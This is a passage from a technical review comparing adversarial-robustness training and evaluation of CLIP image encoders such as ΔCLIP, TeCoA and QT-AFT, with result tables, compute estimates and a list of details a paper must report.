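| Data | CLIP's 400 million pairs, then ImageNet with labels | DataComp-1B, with original and generated captions |
| Attacked training images, counting repeats | 2.6 million | 5.76 billion |
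| PGD steps in training | 10 | 2, then 3, then 4 |
| Training budget | 4/255 | 4/255, then 8/255 |
| Training task | Classify images | Match images with captions and generate captions |
| ImageNet, clean | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 42.5 | 60.0 |

ΔCLIP's training has three stages, which process 5.12 billion images at 112×112 pixels, 512 million at 224×224 and 128 million at 336×336. Using small images keeps the compute for the long first stage manageable, because each has a quarter as many patches as a 224×224 image. The text encoder was trained on clean data with the same schedule and stays frozen during adversarial training.

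Counting the patches that pass through the encoder, including during attack steps, gives an estimate of training computation. By this count, ΔCLIP's adversarial training processed about 260 times as many patches as TeCoA's fine-tuning. ΔCLIP's encoder is also twice as large, so its training took roughly 500 times the computation, which amounts to about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

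But TeCoA starts from a trained CLIP model, and CLIP's original training took about 450 times as much computation as the fine-tuning by the same estimate. ΔCLIP's image encoder therefore took roughly as much computation as CLIP's training and TeCoA's fine-tuning combined. It trained on attacked images from the start, whereas nearly all of the computation behind TeCoA went into training on clean images.

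TeCoA and ΔCLIP have about the same accuracy on clean ImageNet images, so clean accuracy doesn't explain ΔCLIP's lead under attack. The attack causes TeCoA to misclassify 43% of the images it originally classified correctly, compared with 20% for ΔCLIP.

Wang and colleagues publish no ablation experiments for ΔCLIP, which would change one ingredient at a time. They mention that caption generation helped both clean accuracy and robustness in early tests, but give no figures. Results on other datasets give some indication of what individual ingredients contribute. All values below are from their paper.

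| Dataset | Clean: TeCoA, ΔCLIP | 4/255: TeCoA, ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP's robust lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9, 74.8 | 42.5, 60.0 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.1, 66.7 | 30.6, 49.4 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4, 91.3 | 41.9, 81.5 | 39.6 |
| ObjectNet | 39.6, 63.3 | 13.1, 42.9 | 29.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 37.8, 91.7 | 8.5, 88.0 | 79.5 |
| EuroSAT | 22.5, 37.8 | 6.5, 5.0 | −1.5 |

ImageNet-V2 is a later set of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. ΔCLIP's lead on it is about the same as on ImageNet, which makes it less likely that the lead comes from copies of ImageNet validation images in DataComp-1B.

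The lead is larger on most datasets that TeCoA didn't train on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to TeCoA overfitting the small, uniform dataset it fine-tunes on. The web data probably contributes too. Among undefended ViT-L/14 models, one trained on LAION-400M scores 89.6% on clean Stanford Cars images and OpenAI's scores 77.9%, so the choice of web data alone can add nearly 12 points.

The Stanford Cars result deserves an independent check. The attack causes ΔCLIP to misclassify only 4% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 20% on ImageNet, although distinguishing similar car models should be easy to disrupt. Good first checks would be to search DataComp-1B for copies of the test photographs and to run standard AutoAttack.

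The attack budget used in training may also matter. In the same tests, raising TeCoA's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 increased its score at 4/255 by 6.8 points, from 35.7% to 42.5%. ΔCLIP's last stage, which trains at 8/255, could have a similar effect. The larger input may also add a little, since Singh, Croce and Hein gained 1.2 points at 4/255 just by testing on larger images.

Two experiments would separate the main factors. Fine-tuning an undefended ViT-H/14 CLIP model with TeCoA or FARE at 336×336 pixels would show how much of ΔCLIP's lead comes from its encoder and input size. Training ΔCLIP with ViT-L/14 at 224×224 would show how much of the lead remains with a smaller encoder and input. The first experiment could use existing weights and would take a small fraction of the computation needed for the second.

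The results support the claim that ΔCLIP is much more robust than TeCoA, but without such experiments they don't show how much of the gain comes from adversarial training from scratch. ΔCLIP's score of 60.0% also matches the best score in RobustBench's list of supervised models, 59.68%, within a margin of about ±3 points, and ΔCLIP reaches it without ImageNet labels.

### Data and size in ordinary models

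*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured how data and model size affect robustness across 36 image models, including CLIP models. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

Their attacks are very different from PGD. They use no gradients, place no limit on the size of a change, and fall into six groups: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric masks laid over the image, inserted objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur (ImageNet-C), and artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). The score is the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the six groups. For a training set of $x$ images, the fitted trend in percent is

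$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x .$$

Ten times as much training data goes with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower. The trend for model size is steeper, at 13.4 points for ten times as many weights. Models trained on more data also tend to be larger (correlation 0.59), so part of the apparent effect of data may come from size.

Data quality also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, a model trained without labels on a curated dataset, has the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models, which are image-text models similar to CLIP, come close but don't match it, despite being trained on about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models do worse than the trend predicts, although for a given architecture they nearly always improve with more data.

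These trends can't predict robustness to white-box attacks. Undefended CLIP scores 0.0% on ImageNet at 2/255 with both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, so a larger encoder alone doesn't help at that budget. FARE results for the same two encoders show that the larger one does help after adversarial training.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that the adversarial fine-tuning method AdvFLYP improved steadily as more web images were added. The main experiments used only one million pairs, to save time and to stay close to the size of ImageNet, so AdvFLYP's published scores are not the best the method can reach.

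### Protocols in 2025 and 2026

The table shows ImageNet results for eight papers from 2025 and 2026. Dashes mark details that are unconfirmed or don't apply. Rows with the same letter in the last column are similar enough to compare directly, within limits.

| Method | Fine-tuning data | Encoder | Training budget | Test budget | Attack | Test images | Prompts | Robust accuracy | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
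| ΔCLIP | DataComp-1B (from scratch) | ViT-H/14, 336 px | 4/255, then 8/255 | 4/255 | Two APGD attacks | 1,000 | Standard template set | 60.0 | A |
| QT-AFT | ImageNet, generated captions | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 4/255 | Two APGD attacks | 1,000 | "a photo of ..." | 32.3 | A |
| QT-AFT | ImageNet, generated captions | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 4/255 | Two APGD attacks | 1,000 | "a photo of ..." | 19.6 | |
| UCAT | TinyImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 1/255 | AutoAttack, "rand" | Not 1,000 | – | 20.15 | B |
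| SAFT-L | TinyImageNet, generated descriptions | ViT-B/32 | – | 1/255 | AutoAttack | – | – | 20.2 | B |
| AdvFLYP | 1 million web pairs | Probably ViT-B/32 | – | 1/255 | AutoAttack | Not 1,000 | "This is a photo of a ..." | 29.47 | |
| TTC | None | Probably ViT-B/32 | – | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps, on bare CLIP | Not 1,000 | – | 38.41 | |
| R-TPT | None | ResNet-50 | – | Probably 1/255 | PGD, 7 steps, on bare CLIP | – | Tuned for each image | 47.7 | |
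| BaP | 1,000 attacked ImageNet images | ViT-B/16 | – | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps, includes the detector | – | – | 27.2 | |

Some entries are inferences from the published numbers. Accuracy on 1,000 images is always a multiple of 0.1 points, so 20.15% must come from a different number of images. The encoders marked "probably" are inferred from the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP in those papers, which is just under 60%.

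ΔCLIP and QT-AFT with ViT-L/14 are one pair of models that can be compared, because both papers tested the released TeCoA and FARE models. TeCoA scores 42.5% in one paper and 42.0% in the other, and FARE scores 35.4% and 33.2%. These differences of at most about 2 points are far smaller than ΔCLIP's 27.7-point lead over QT-AFT. ΔCLIP is therefore the more robust model on ImageNet, but its lead doesn't show that its method is better, because the encoder, input size and data also differ.

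UCAT and SAFT-L have the same encoder, training images and test budget, and both papers also report 100-step PGD. UCAT scores 22.2% under that attack and SAFT-L 22.7%. This gap is smaller than the differences between the two papers' results for the same baselines. TGA-ZSR scores 20.4% in the UCAT paper and 21.1% in the SAFT-L paper, TeCoA scores 18.5% and 16.0%, and FARE scores 5.2% and 10.5%. UCAT has a slightly larger lead over TGA-ZSR, but SAFT-L has a much larger lead over TeCoA. The two methods are probably within a few points of each other, and these results don't establish which is better.

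For the other methods, comparisons inside a single paper are safer, such as the BaP paper's tests of TTC and R-TPT.

### Making two results comparable

UCAT's 20.15% and QT-AFT's 19.6% with ViT-B/16 are close, and both papers describe the attack as AutoAttack and the setting as zero-shot. Comparing the two figures still takes four steps.

UCAT and QT-AFT report nearly equal robust accuracy, but UCAT's figure is for 1/255 and QT-AFT's is for 4/255. At 1/255, QT-AFT's accuracy must lie between its 19.6% at 4/255 and its clean accuracy of 51.9%. FARE (4/255) with ViT-B/32 has a similar clean accuracy (51.1%) and scores 29.6% at 2/255, which suggests about 40% at 1/255, so QT-AFT would probably score about 40% too. The three ViT-B/32 models in the opening table, all trained at 1/255, keep between 1% and 15% of their robust accuracy when the budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255. If UCAT behaves like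 them, it would score at most 3% at 4/255. On these estimates, QT-AFT has a large lead at either budget.

UCAT's evaluation used the "rand" version of AutoAttack, which omits the targeted DLR loss. An evaluator could run the same attack on both models, using APGD with cross-entropy and with targeted DLR, for 100 iterations each and in 32-bit arithmetic.

Both models should be tested on the same images, with the same prompts and class embeddings for the attack as well as for scoring. The 5,000 validation images that RobustBench lists would be enough, with a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points for each model.

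After the first three steps, the result supports a claim about two released models, and that claim should include their encoders and training data. A claim about the methods themselves requires training both with the same encoder, images and budget. QT-AFT's fine-tuning on ViT-B/16 took about ten hours on one A100 graphics card, so retraining UCAT at a similar scale should be feasible.

Retraining UCAT on ImageNet could reverse the order again. In the QT-AFT paper's tests with ViT-B/16, TeCoA scores 32.8% on ImageNet, 13.2 points more than QT-AFT. UCAT beats TeCoA by 3 points in the UCAT paper's AutoAttack test. If UCAT kept even part of that lead after retraining, it would beat QT-AFT by a wide margin on ImageNet, though perhaps not on unseen datasets, where QT-AFT does better than TeCoA.

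Claims about QT-AFT should also mention its captions. Generating them took about ten days on two A100 GPUs, almost 50 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning ViT-B/16. Reusing the captions avoids this computation, and generating them with a smaller model reduces it. A captioning model with 3 billion parameters took three days on one GPU and gave nearly the same average robust accuracy on the other datasets (25.5% instead of 25.8%).

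### What a paper must report

A detail is essential if readers can't interpret the score without it, or if changing it can move the score by several points. That leaves seven items:

1. The norm and the budget in pixel units, for both training and testing.
2. Each attack that ran, with its loss, number of steps, step size and numerical precision, and whether it targeted the complete system. The score of undefended CLIP under the same attack should accompany this.
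3. The number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and clean accuracy on those same images.
4. The prompts used for scoring and for the attack.
5. The encoder, its input size and its starting weights.
6. The training images, labels and captions, the number of attacked images processed, and any data used to choose settings or decide when to stop.
7. The origin of each baseline score: copied from another paper, measured on released weights, or measured on a retrained model, with its training settings.

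Authors can leave the remaining settings out of the paper and give them in the published code. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, for example, a tenfold change in weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, moved FARE's ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points.
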